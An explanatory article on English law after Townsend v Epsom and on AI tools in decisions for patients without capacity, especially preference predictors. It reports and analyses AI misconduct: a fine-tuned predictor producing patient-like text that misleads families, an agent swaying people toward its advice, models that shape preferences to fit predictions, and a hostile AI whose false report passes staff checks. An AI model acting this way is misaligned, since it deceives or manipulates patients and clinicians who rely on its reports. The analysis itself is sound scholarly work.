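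The patient's doctors agreed that he would never regain consciousness, but his family disagreed. They described him following them with his eyes, blinking on request, reacting to music, and squeezing his wife's hand harder when they asked. The consultant leading his care reported eye opening and reflex responses, but no reliable evidence of communication.

In the autumn the hospital obtained reports from three outside specialists, who all considered further treatment inappropriate. Two had examined Mr Barnor. The third, Professor Lynne Turner-Stokes, had only spoken to his clinicians, and mostly advised on procedure. She distinguished a clinical decision not to offer a treatment, which a family would normally challenge by judicial review, from a best-interests decision, which could go to the Court of Protection. She warned that doctors often confused the two in their notes, and said the team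 should check its own. According to the family, the hospital did not give them the reports until February 2026, although the parties disagreed about one of the three.

On 30 January 2026 Mr Barnor's long-term dialysis line failed, and doctors fitted a temporary one. A week later they told the family that they would not insert another long-term line. The family's solicitor asked the hospital to continue treatment until the dispute was resolved. On 11 February the hospital's solicitors replied that dialysis would end with that day's session and he would probably die within days. They said this was a clinical decision, so a court had no best-interests decision to make.

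His daughter, Lesley Barnor Townsend, applied to the Court of Protection herself. Mrs Justice Theis refused her permission to bring the case. She reasoned that a patient with capacity cannot compel doctors to give a treatment, and that a court deciding on behalf of a patient without capacity has no greater power. The Court of Appeal heard the family's appeal on 23 February and told the parties the next day that it had succeeded. Mr Barnor died on the morning of 27 February, a few hours before the hearing on his best interests.

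Lord Justice Baker gave his reasons on 3 March, and the other two judges agreed. Every decision about the care of an adult without capacity must be a best-interests decision, with "no carve out for 'clinical decisions'". If everyone agrees that life-sustaining treatment should stop, doctors can stop it without going to court. If discussion or mediation fails to resolve a disagreement, the NHS must bring the case to the Court of Protection and pay for it. A hospital cannot avoid this duty by first withdrawing treatment on clinical grounds.

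He relied partly on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Aintree v James* (2013), Lady Hale held that doctors have to decide whether life-sustaining treatment is in the patient's best interests. In *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018), Lady Black held that families and doctors need not go to court if they agree, but that a case "can and should" go there if they disagree. The hospital had relied on *Burke* (2005), in which the court held that doctors need not provide treatment they consider inappropriate. Burke was an adult with capacity, and the court decided his case before the Act came into force.

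However, Lord Justice Baker kept the core of *Burke*, so the Court of Protection still cannot order doctors to give a treatment they consider clinically inappropriate. The Court of Appeal declined to declare that dialysis should resume before the next hearing, because a new line would have been invasive and risky.

### Objections, and the appeal to the Supreme Court

Capsticks, the law firm that acted for the hospital, argues that the ruling merges two separate steps. In its view, a doctor first decides which treatments are clinically appropriate, as with any patient, and the question of which one is in the best interests of a patient without capacity comes only after that. Capsticks also sees a conflict in the judgment, because if the court can find that a treatment is in the patient's interests but cannot make anyone provide it, a hearing may cost money and distress the family without changing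 the outcome.

Decisions about resuscitation are a particular worry. The courts previously required doctors to consult on these decisions but not to obtain agreement. *Townsend v Epsom* (2026), an article by Hill Dickinson, another law firm that advises health bodies, concludes that these decisions now appear to need a best-interests approach even when resuscitation has no realistic chance of success. The firm reports that urgent applications have already begun. It still sees room for clinical judgement about which options are possible, appropriate or safe. If a court favoured a treatment that the team would not give, the hospital would have to look for another team that would.

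On 5 March the court added words to its summary to limit the duty to refer disputes to disagreements about continuing life-sustaining treatment. It did not change the broader statement that all decisions must be best-interests decisions. Ruck Keene, in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?*, points out that, read literally, this statement covers even the funding of cancer drugs. He finds it hard to reconcile with *N v ACCG* (2017), where the Supreme Court held that the Court of Protection can choose only between available options. He also doubts Lord Justice Baker's suggestion that a revised code of practice could adopt a different approach, since a code can only reflect the law.

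These critics have a stake in the matter, since Capsticks wrote the letter that the court criticised and the hospital's barrister belongs to the same chambers as Ruck Keene. But the problem they describe is real. RH's case was the first reported one that a hospital brought because it thought *Townsend* obliged it to. His doctors had believed he was dying and had planned no new interventions. On legal advice, they began kidney support and other treatment while the dispute continued, and the kidney support caused significant blood loss. He also came off mechanical ventilation within two days, and his mother felt that he had improved a great deal since the kidney support began. The judge accepted the unanimous medical evidence that he could not recover and approved palliative care, describing *Townsend*'s effect on the case as marginal.

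The ruling may change on appeal. The UK Supreme Court gave the hospital permission to appeal in June 2026 and has listed the hearing for 12 and 13 January 2027, according to its case summary, *Townsend (Respondent) v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust (Appellant)* (2026). The court will consider whether an NHS commissioning body must apply to the Court of Protection when doctors do not offer a treatment because they consider it clinically inappropriate. Mrs Townsend is separately challenging the refusal of interim relief.

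### An AI that advises against a treatment

*Townsend* did not involve AI, so we can only infer what it means for AI. If a doctor cannot avoid the best-interests process by calling a decision clinical, a hospital presumably can't avoid it by citing an algorithm. Suppose the system in the invented case gives the 71-year-old woman a very low chance of recovery, and the consultant proposes to stop ventilation. The estimate is one piece of medical evidence, and the consultant still has to work through section 4 and consult her son. If he continues to object, the hospital must take the case to court before withdrawing treatment.

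The harder problem arises before a case reaches court, because people can dispute a decision only if they know about it. Mr Barnor's family knew about dialysis because he was already receiving it. A system that leaves a treatment off its ranked list, or shows the doctor only treatments above some threshold, might remove an option before anyone has discussed it. The son could not have objected to the loss of a treatment he had never heard of. A patient with no family would be worse off still, since staff will not call an advocate about withholding treatment unless they realise they are withholding it.

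AI could also weaken the second opinion, which Lady Black called a crucial part of the scrutiny in these cases. The second doctor should come from outside the organisation, examine the patient and reach an independent judgement. Two doctors at different hospitals who consult the same model may both make its mistakes, so a second opinion should state whether the doctor used AI and, if so, which system.

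If the Supreme Court restores a separate stage for clinical decisions, an AI system that helps doctors decide what to offer will have the most influence at that stage. Families would then have to rely mainly on second opinions and judicial review, so it would be more important for the hospital to disclose what the system advised.

### Using AI to assess capacity

39 Essex Chambers' March digest calls it "profoundly problematic" to let AI go beyond transcribing an interview and complete an assessment of capacity or best interests, even with a human in the loop. The digest adds that using AI in material for the Court of Protection carries significant legal risks until the courts have ruled on AI-assisted evidence, especially if the author doesn't disclose its use.

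Their concern follows *Scribe and prejudice?*, a report by the British Ada Lovelace Institute on AI transcription tools in social care. It covers children's services more than adults'. Social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools produced but disagreed widely about how reliable the tools were. One described a summary that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned suicide. The report does not establish how often such errors happen, but it shows how a false statement can enter an official record under a professional's name.

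The Act itself gives another reason for caution. It requires an assessor to find out whether a particular person, with suitable help, can use particular information at the time of the assessment. The assessor does this mostly by talking with the person, so a model that receives only a written account of the conversation depends on what somebody else noticed and chose to record.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. The study used the files of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred to a hospital board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology. Two doctors turned each file into a short anonymous case description and removed wording that revealed the board's conclusion. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet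 then chose between four legal categories and no guardianship, with the relevant articles of the civil code in the prompt.

Gemini matched the board most often, in 86.3% of cases. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 across the models, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The models gave mostly the same answers a few weeks later. A program that always chose guardianship for mental illness or deficiency would have matched the board in 65.8% of cases, because the board put that share of patients in that category.

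Accuracy fell to 29.6% for guardianship on grounds of old age, disability or serious illness. This category legally depends on the person's own request, but the case descriptions omitted whether a request had been made. The models may have erred because they lacked this fact rather than because they misread the law.

These results contradict the 39 Essex view less directly than they first appear to, because specialists had already examined each patient and the models received their findings. One sample description included impaired insight and judgement, difficulty following the interview, and scores for memory and daily living. The models also classified patients under a law that asks about guardianship in general rather than capacity for one decision. Newer models would probably classify better, but better classification would not replace a missing examination. Aydogan and colleagues want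 any use limited to decision support under expert supervision. A model could reasonably check a finished assessment for missing steps, such as explaining the information in simpler words.

### Must families be told about the AI, or agree to it?

The Mental Capacity Act contains no specific duty to tell relatives that staff used AI, and relatives of an adult generally have no power to consent to its use. The duty to consult them may still lead staff to disclose it. If an AI system's recovery estimate is one of the main reasons for proposing to stop treatment, a son cannot say much about whether the estimate fits his mother unless he knows about it. Routine software, such as a program that sorts test results, does not raise this issue.

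Public views on this are only beginning to emerge. *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* (Pruski, Rollings and Withers, 2026) reports on four focus groups held in 2025 with 21 people: health professionals, members of the public, sixth-form students and retirees. Asked whether anything would change if they were consenting for someone else, participants broadly thought the ordinary rules should apply, including attention to the patient's wishes. The researchers found no additional barriers to AI in proxy decisions.

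They disagreed more about whether staff should ask permission. One professional thought consent was unnecessary if AI only informed a clinician's decision, since clinicians do not normally list all their sources. A member of the public liked the idea of a right to refuse AI but doubted it was practical, comparing it to refusing to let the hospital use Outlook. The students thought informed consent was crucial while the technology was new. One student would refuse AI on another person's behalf if it only made care faster, but would reluctantly accept it if it could do something that people could not.

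The study had only 21 volunteers, many of whom had worked in healthcare or wanted to, so it is useful for finding arguments but not for measuring opinion. The researchers also planned a group of migrants, but nobody volunteered. The most workable position in the discussions is that staff can tell relatives that AI contributed to a major decision without giving them a veto, which they do not have over any other source of medical advice.

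### Surrogates in the United States

Relatives have more authority in the United States, where the rules are mainly state law. A patient can appoint a health care agent. If the patient has not, most states list who decides, typically starting with the spouse and then adult children. In such a state, the son in the invented case might have the authority to accept or refuse treatment for his mother, so an AI estimate would matter mainly by influencing his decision. Surrogates usually put substituted judgement before best interests. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing proof of a patient's wishes before anyone withdrew life-sustaining treatment.

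Texas's rule for disputes is very different from the one in *Townsend*. If an ethics committee agrees with the doctors that life-sustaining treatment is inappropriate, the hospital may stop it after 25 days' notice unless another provider accepts the patient. However, Texas requires more disclosure than England. Since January 2026, its AI law has required providers to tell patients, or their personal representatives, when they use AI in treatment, though in an emergency they can do so afterwards.

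### Decisions made solely by automated means

Data-protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision can use health data only if the person has given explicit consent, or if the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest under a law that contains suitable safeguards.

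The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which relax the rule on solely automated decisions for most personal data but keep a restriction for health data. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A significant decision taken this way may use health data only if the patient explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract with the patient or required or authorised by law.

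A sedated patient cannot give explicit consent. The new articles refer to consent by the person whose data it is and do not mention surrogates, so it's uncertain whether an attorney could consent on the patient's behalf. Hospitals normally process health data on a different ground, the provision of care, which needs no consent. That ground allows an AI system to read the patient's record and advise a doctor, but not to make a significant decision alone. The separate ground for protecting the vital interests of someone who cannot consent does not allow the system to make such a decision either.

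Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act looks like weak legal authority for a solely automated decision, because it protects a person who has formed a reasonable belief about the patient's interests, and in such a decision nobody has formed one. A hospital relying on section 5 would also have to show a substantial public interest. It is safer to keep a clinician meaningfully involved in every significant decision about a patient without capacity.

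What counts as meaningful is still debatable. A doctor who approves a prepared order without considering it probably falls short. A ventilator that raises oxygen slightly within limits set that morning is probably not taking a significant decision each time, and the clinician who set the limits has been involved in the treatment. A system that managed sedation for several days and switched drugs by itself would be much harder to defend.

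Advice may also count as a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The ruling does not bind British courts, and it concerned loans. If the same reasoning applied to hospitals, a recovery estimate that staff routinely followed could fall under Article 22 even though a consultant signed the final order.

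The law also gives people information about a solely automated decision after it is made, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest it. An unconscious patient cannot use any of these safeguards without help. A hospital that relied on them would have to name someone to receive the information and challenge the decision for the patient, and would have to name that person early enough for a challenge to affect the treatment.

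## Should an AI predict what the patient would have wanted?

Under both the best-interests and substituted-judgement legal standards, the people deciding for a patient need to know what the patient would have wanted, but often nobody does. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked capacity when they faced a key medical decision. Many patients have never written down their wishes, and the documents that exist are often too vague or do not fit the situation. Relatives then must rely on memory, and many later feel guilty or doubt their decision. Some researchers therefore propose a preference predictor, a model that estimates which treatment a patient without capacity would have chosen.

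### How accurately relatives predict

The case for a predictor depends on how often relatives are wrong. The usual evidence is a 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. It covered studies in which people said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Ahmad (2025) writes in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that even close relatives rarely exceed this figure.

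Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, make the much stronger claim that surrogates are "no more reliable than chance". Their own figures do not support it, because elsewhere in the paper they report errors in a third to a half of cases, citing the 2006 review and a 2007 study, among others. The 2007 study tested whether relatives could predict a patient's consent to critical care research, not to treatment. The relatives were right in only a little over half of cases, according to Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. A son may know that his mother would refuse a feeding tube without knowing whether she would join a drug trial.

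For treatment decisions, 68% is therefore the better estimate of relatives' accuracy. It comes from people who could still state their own preferences, so it only approximates how well relatives predict the wishes of patients who cannot. Even at 68%, relatives would be wrong in about one decision in three.

### Two designs

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the survey-based design in 2014. It would work in four steps:

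1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experience of illness. They also ask which treatments each person would want in various hypothetical situations.
2. A statistical model learns which characteristics go with which choices.
3. When a patient loses capacity, staff enter that patient's characteristics.
4. The model estimates how likely the patient would be to choose each treatment.

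Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer who develops a chest infection. The model would compare her with thousands of similar people who had said whether they would want intensive care.

Rid and Wendler suggested three possible roles for the prediction. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that stands unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that stands unless there is compelling evidence that it conflicts with the patient's values. The strong default would give a statistical estimate more authority than most relatives have in England.

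Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised design in 2024. It takes a large language model and trains it further (fine-tunes it) on the patient's emails, blog posts, social media and medical records. Marchegiani (2026) explains in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, from patterns in a vast body of text, and that fine-tuning shifts those predictions towards the patient's own vocabulary, tone and common views. Staff would then describe the medical situation and ask the model what the patient would choose.

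Patients could also prepare the model while they are well, for example by using an app to answer questions that force them to trade one outcome against another. Ideally they would choose which records the model may use. A hospital could run it on its own computers so that private messages stay within the hospital.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer critics of their proposal and review the early evidence. The closest thing to a working version is a 2025 prototype by Starke and colleagues, which uses a different kind of machine learning and reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is about the same as the 68% for relatives. The figure for relatives comes from earlier studies of surrogates, so a gap of two or three percentage points means little.

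They also cite a study that used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations predicted participants' survey answers about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time, for example, a score of 85% would mean that only 68% of the predictions were right. Marchegiani adds that the study gave the model each interview transcript to read and did no fine-tuning, which makes it weak evidence for the design that Earp and colleagues propose.

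Experts interviewed for Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* said that no hospital had deployed an AI system to predict what patients would have wanted by October 2025. Ahmad, who works with the trauma department at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, was taking the first steps towards a pilot there. No later deployment is known, and Earp and colleagues had not yet finished their own prototype in April 2026.

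### Whose preference does the model predict?

Suppose a survey-based predictor estimates that 70% of women like the 71-year-old in the invented case would refuse long-term ventilation. Critics object that this describes other women. They argue that even if the prediction were right, her doctors would be acting on her age and education, but respecting her autonomy requires acting on reasons she would recognise as her own.

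The personalised design is meant to meet this objection. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that supports its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote about a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke. John said he would never want to be kept alive like that. His family could then judge how much weight the email deserves.

Marchegiani replies that such a model is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If John's email exists, his family should read it. Fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and any sign that he was joking, all of which they would want to know. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, probably in his style, but its content will come from patterns in the general training data. The family would be getting something close to the survey-based predictor without realising it.

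This behaviour is misaligned. Fine-tuning trains the system to produce text that resembles the patient's writing, but the family assumes the system is working out what the patient would choose. The two goals coincide only when the patient wrote something relevant to the decision.

Earp and colleagues accept that a fine-tuned model might fall back on its general training, but they regard this as a technical problem and think only testing can show how large it is. Marchegiani would avoid it with a "Patient Preference Retriever", which searches the patient's writings and quotes relevant passages with their date and source. It sorts the passages into those for and against a treatment.

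An AI's prediction might be useful even when no single piece of evidence settles what the patient would have wanted. A person's writings may contain hundreds of faint clues, and a model might combine them better than a tired relative could, though nobody has yet shown that one does. A system that only retrieves relevant passages has a practical advantage, because a relative can check its output against what they know of the patient.

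A language model may also fail to use a preference stated in plain words. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) asked four models to advise on one cancer case and one cardiology case. Each case had 13 versions. Twelve included a statement of the patient's values, such as caring more about quality than length of life, and one did not. The models also rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5.

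Every answer acknowledged the patient's values, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (The paper also gives "3% to 7%", which is inconsistent with its other figures.) DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction the patient's values implied, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time. The models' ratings also differed when no preference was stated, with GPT-5.2 averaging 3.5 and two others averaging 2.0.

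The pilot was small, the models scored their own advice, and nobody established how much that advice should have changed. Some treatments suit almost any patient, so a small change is not always a failure. Still, a summary that mentions a patient's wish for comfort is poor evidence that the wish affected the recommendation.

### Preferences that change after illness

People often misjudge how they would feel about living with a serious illness or disability. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone whose online posts consistently suggest that they would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury. Many people who have such an injury find life better than they had expected. An AI that predicted the patient's wishes from those earlier posts would repeat the misjudgment.

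Prince and colleagues cite a 2014 review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable but about 30% changed. They argue that this limits every method that relies on a patient's past views, including asking relatives. Earp and colleagues add that a model could draw on messages from the last few weeks, while an advance directive may be many years old.

Both replies are fair, but relatives can watch how the patient responds now, which a model trained on old emails cannot do. Such evidence helped to decide RFA's case. Prince and colleagues themselves want the patient's likely future wellbeing to count alongside any prediction, especially when the model predicts that the patient would refuse life-sustaining treatment, because a mistake there could be fatal.

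### Checking a prediction when the patient cannot answer

Developers normally test a prediction by waiting to see what happens, but they can rarely do this with a prediction of what a patient would have wanted. The patient cannot say whether the model is right, and will probably die if doctors withdraw treatment. A patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness, so even their later opinion is not conclusive evidence of what they would have said before it.

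Earp and colleagues concede all of this and point out that nobody can check a relative's guess either. They propose asking people who still have capacity about hypothetical illnesses and seeing whether a model or a relative predicts their answers better. Researchers could also study people who are about to lose capacity, using only older data for the prediction, and ask them again if they recover. These studies would show which method is better on average, but not whether a prediction was right for a particular unconscious patient.

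In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) show how much it matters that people in such tests can respond to the AI. They built an AI agent to act as a person's proxy in advance care planning, the process of discussing and recording wishes for future care. Fifteen adults aged 40 or over entered their goals, the daily activities they valued, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. The participants then read five scenarios and decided in each whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). After each decision, the agent gave its own recommendation with reasons, then used the participant's feedback to shape its next answer.

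Before seeing the agent's advice, participants made the choice it recommended in 56 of 75 decisions (74.7%). After seeing it, they switched to its recommendation in nine more, raising agreement to 65 (86.7%). Giving everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, so the personal information added very little in this small sample.

The nine changes of mind may have been improvements, since the agent's reasons could have included something the participant had overlooked. The agent may also have simply persuaded the participant. Either way, a study that counts these changes as successes is partly measuring the agent's influence on people who, unlike unconscious patients, can be persuaded and can object.

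Sharadin points out in *Predicting and Preferring* that a model rewarded for accuracy can get better at predicting preferences either by changing its prediction to fit the person or by changing the person to fit its prediction. Ordinary training does not favour the first method over the second. For example, a patient who wakes and learns that the model predicted they would want further surgery might gradually come to want it. Sharadin argues that developers should have to show that a model has no incentive to shape preferences before anyone tests it on patients, and that they do not yet know how to do so.

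### When the family disagrees with the model

Many people like the idea of a predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want one to contribute to decisions if they lost capacity after a car accident, and 15.2% would not. In a separate study, 21 of 26 people who had served as surrogates were in favour. Concerns raised in that study included that hospitals might use predictors to limit expensive treatment and that predictors might be biased against minorities. German doctors who answered a questionnaire were more hesitant, partly because they could not see how an AI would reach its conclusion.

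Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry about cases where the model contradicts the family. They describe Ms P, who is on a ventilator with sepsis and failing kidneys. Her children have watched her quality of life decline and doubt that dialysis would help her. Suppose a model trained partly on cheerful Facebook posts from three years ago predicts that she would want dialysis. A family under strain may find it hard to resist a numerical prediction because it looks like an answer. Where substituted judgement comes first, as in American courts, doctors might also feel bound to follow a tool that is supposed to provide it.

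Earp and colleagues reply that using the model would be voluntary, that families would receive counselling about what the result means, and that people would remain responsible for the decision. They add that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that a conflict with the model might even be useful if it revealed that a relative was thinking about money or their own grief. But a son who knows his mother well could then have to defend his motives because he disagreed with a system that might be wrong about three times in ten.

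In England, a prediction would be at most one piece of evidence about the patient's wishes, considered alongside the other best-interests factors, so it could not lawfully settle the decision by itself. This role may suit it better. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that preference prediction could also improve best-interests decisions.

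Prince and colleagues consider using AI more widely, in disputes about whether further treatment is futile. Depending on what the parties mean by futile, an AI might predict whether the patient would accept the likely quality of life, estimate the chance of survival, or compare the treatment's cost with its expected benefit. It might also list the points on which the family and doctors disagree. None of this can determine how small a chance is too small, because that is a judgement about values. If the AI's output conflicts with both sides' views, it could also add a third position to the dispute.

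They hold that a model must be at least as accurate as current practice, but that this accuracy alone is not enough to justify using it. If most patients would rather have a relative decide, even knowing that the relative would predict their wishes less accurately, respecting their autonomy may rule out the model or at least require involving the family. A hospital could ask patients who still have capacity which they would prefer.

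### Groups that the data misrepresent

Ahmad explains how a predictor could get minority patients' wishes wrong, using the example of do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to attempt CPR. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have these orders. The difference reflects cultural preferences but also mistrust and a history of poor treatment. A model trained on hospital records could learn that being Black predicts wanting resuscitation, and wrongly predict this for a Black man who does not want it. Making the model recommend the orders equally often for every group would not fix the problem, because it would ignore real differences in what people want.

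Wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation is worse than wrongly predicting that they would want it, because the patient may die, whereas doctors and relatives can usually reconsider a decision to resuscitate. Ahmad therefore suggests training models with a heavier penalty for wrongly predicting a refusal. An overall accuracy figure such as 70.6% does not distinguish between the two errors, so a hospital would need to see each one separately for each group of patients.

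Some patients would also expect their family to decide together, as in many Confucian and Islamic traditions, so one individual's preference may be the wrong thing for a model to predict. Ahmad and the proposers expect personal data to help with these problems, but it would help some patients less than others. A patient who has written little, or whose language and culture are rare in the training data, would get a prediction based mostly on other people's data.

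### Recording wishes in advance

Funer and Hempeler would put more of the effort into helping people record their wishes while they still can, for two reasons. First, a recorded wish is direct evidence of what the patient thought, while a prediction is an inference. Second, someone who signs a refusal of ventilation is exercising their autonomy by making a decision, which even a perfectly accurate prediction of that refusal cannot replace. The law in England makes a similar distinction, since a valid advance decision can bind doctors.

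The proposers agree that a clear and recent directive would be better than a prediction, but they note that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning changes treatment at the end of life or makes it fit patients' goals more closely. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge the mixed record and think digital tools could make planning easier to start and revise.

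A pilot study offers some early support for this. An AI voice assistant talked to older emergency patients about their end-of-life wishes, and 49 of 55 completed the conversation (Northeastern University, 2026). This shows that patients will use such a tool, but not that their later care will match what they said.

The two proposals can also be combined. Two commentators cited by Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor draft an advance directive for the person to correct. This removes the worst problem with prediction, because the person checks the result while they can still answer. It would be a sensible first use of the technology, provided that the person states their own view before seeing the draft. Participants in Sim and colleagues' study readily changed their minds.

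For patients who have already lost capacity and left no instructions, the evidence supports at most a modest role for AI. A tool that finds the patient's own words could help relatives and doctors now, if it has lawful access to those words. A predictor that is about as accurate as relatives could reasonably be tested as an aid to discussion, particularly for patients who have no relatives to ask. The evidence so far does not justify using a predictor by default.

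### Children and others who never had capacity

These arguments depend on the patient having once had settled preferences that a model could infer. Newborns and adults with severe, lifelong learning disabilities have never had such preferences. Wilkinson and colleagues examine whether a predictor could instead estimate what a child will want in the future.

Hannah, a 12-year-old based on a real British case, had heart failure after treatment for leukaemia and refused a transplant, knowing that she would probably die without it. The real girl later changed her mind, had the operation, and at 18 said she was glad. If a model could have predicted that change of mind, should doctors have overruled her refusal?

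Wilkinson and colleagues think the answer depends on capacity. Adults with capacity are allowed to make choices they will regret. If a young person has the same capacity and the same rights, a forecast of regret is no reason to overrule them, though it could still be worth showing to them. Wilkinson and colleagues leave open the possibility that adolescents' autonomy deserves less weight, a view that some court decisions on blood transfusion appear to support.

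A predictor would be most useful for children who lack capacity now but will probably gain it. Even then, its predictions would not amount to substituted judgement. An adult who loses capacity has already formed views and has a claim to have them respected, but a child's future self does not yet exist and has no authority over the child. The prediction could only help to show what is in the child's best interests, for example by indicating whether she is likely to regret a treatment or keep resisting it.

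These predictions are harder than those for adults, partly because researchers would have to wait years to check them. A treatment can also change the preference being predicted, since some people grow attached to the path they took and others come to regret it. And only children who survive can later say whether they approve. If Hannah had died at 13, nobody could have recorded whether she would have regretted refusing, so the data would include many people who were glad of treatment but nobody who died after refusing it.

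The argument from relatives' poor accuracy does not apply to children either. For adults, a model with 80% accuracy would improve on surrogates who are right 68% of the time. But parents and doctors are trying to decide what would be good for a child, not guess what the child will think at 18, so they cannot be compared with a model by the percentage of correct guesses.

Wilkinson and colleagues consider this kind of prediction inappropriate for patients who will never have capacity. There will never be a competent view to check the prediction against, and predictions from a model built on people without the patient's disability would be guesses about the values of somebody whose life has been very different. Decisions should rest on the patient's best interests, including whatever the patient can show about what they like, fear or resist now, which staff and carers learn by spending time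 with them.

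## What can an AI system and its maker know that the staff do not?

An AI system or its maker often has information relevant to a decision that the staff relying on the system do not have. This is called an information asymmetry. The information may be in the system's data, its internal calculations or its maker's files. Carers and relatives also know things about a patient that no AI system records.

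### Four gaps

Staff may not know what data a system used, how it reached its output, what goal its developers built or trained it to serve, or how well it performs on patients like the one they are treating. The table gives examples for the invented case of the 71-year-old woman.

| Gap | What staff might not know | What she could add if she were awake |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The system read a medication list that is a year out of date. | She stopped taking one of the drugs in the spring. |
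| Reasoning | Her recovery estimate depends mostly on her age. | Almost nothing. |
| Goal | The developer trained the model to predict cost and then relabelled the output as "recovery". | She could ask who benefits, seek another opinion or refuse. |
| Performance | The maker tested the model on very few people who had a cardiac arrest at home. | She could say how she feels and how she responded to similar treatment before. |

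A conscious patient helps most with the data and performance gaps. A relative can supply some of the same facts, but may not know which tablets she took and cannot feel her side effects. A conscious patient knows no more than her doctors about the system's goal, though she can protect herself by refusing. An unconscious patient can neither provide information nor refuse.

The reasoning gap is much the same whether or not the patient is awake, and intensive care staff take it seriously. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 61 intensive care doctors and nurses. They found that how large a role people would give AI in a task depended on whether clinicians could interpret, predict and control the system. If those conditions are missing and the system is less reliable than people, they advise doing without it or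 moving accountability away from the clinicians. If the conditions are missing but the system is at least as reliable as people, they suggest considering full automation.

That last suggestion is hard to apply to patients without capacity, because a hospital often can't tell whether a system is reliable for them. Suppose a maker tests a model on 1,000 patients. It is right for 92% of the 950 without advanced dementia and 60% of the 50 with it, so its overall accuracy is about 90%. The maker can see the 60% in its own results, but a hospital that receives only the overall figure cannot. Patients with advanced dementia are also among the least likely to point out a mistake.

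The goal gap can exist even when the data are correct and the reasoning looks sound. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports an example from Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard, in which a short boy has low growth hormone levels with no clear cause. GPT-4, now an old model, recommended hormone treatment when told to take the view of a children's hormone specialist. When told to take the view of a health insurer's representative, it gave a scientifically grounded argument for refusing treatment. A doctor who saw only one of these answers could not tell from the text which instruction had produced it.

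### A model of trusting an AI that might be hostile

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a paper in economic theory, shows that an AI's false report can pass a check against established medical figures and still do great harm.

In one example, staff know that a risky treatment benefits 40% of patients, but not which ones. Treatment scores +1 for a patient who benefits and −1 for one who doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Treating everyone would average −0.2 per patient, so without further information the staff should treat nobody.

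The staff then let an AI use one more fact about each patient, say a blood marker that 40% of patients have. Staff can count how many patients have the marker, but they do not know how it relates to benefit. The AI reports the proportion who benefit among patients with the marker and among those without it, and staff treat a group if its reported proportion is at least half.

Suppose everyone with the marker benefits and nobody else does. An honest AI reports this, staff treat the 40% who have the marker, and the average score is +0.4. A hostile AI falsely reports that nobody with the marker benefits and that two-thirds of the others do. This matches what the staff already know, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. They treat the 60% without the marker, none of whom benefit, and the average score is −0.6.

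Based on the false report, the staff would have expected +0.2. The actual result is −0.6, the worst possible, because they treat everyone who cannot benefit and nobody who can. The check against the known rate therefore gives no protection in this example. The harm also depends on how informative the marker is. If the marker had nothing to do with benefit, an honest AI would produce no gain and the same lie would cause a loss of only 0.12.

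### Limiting how many patients the AI can affect

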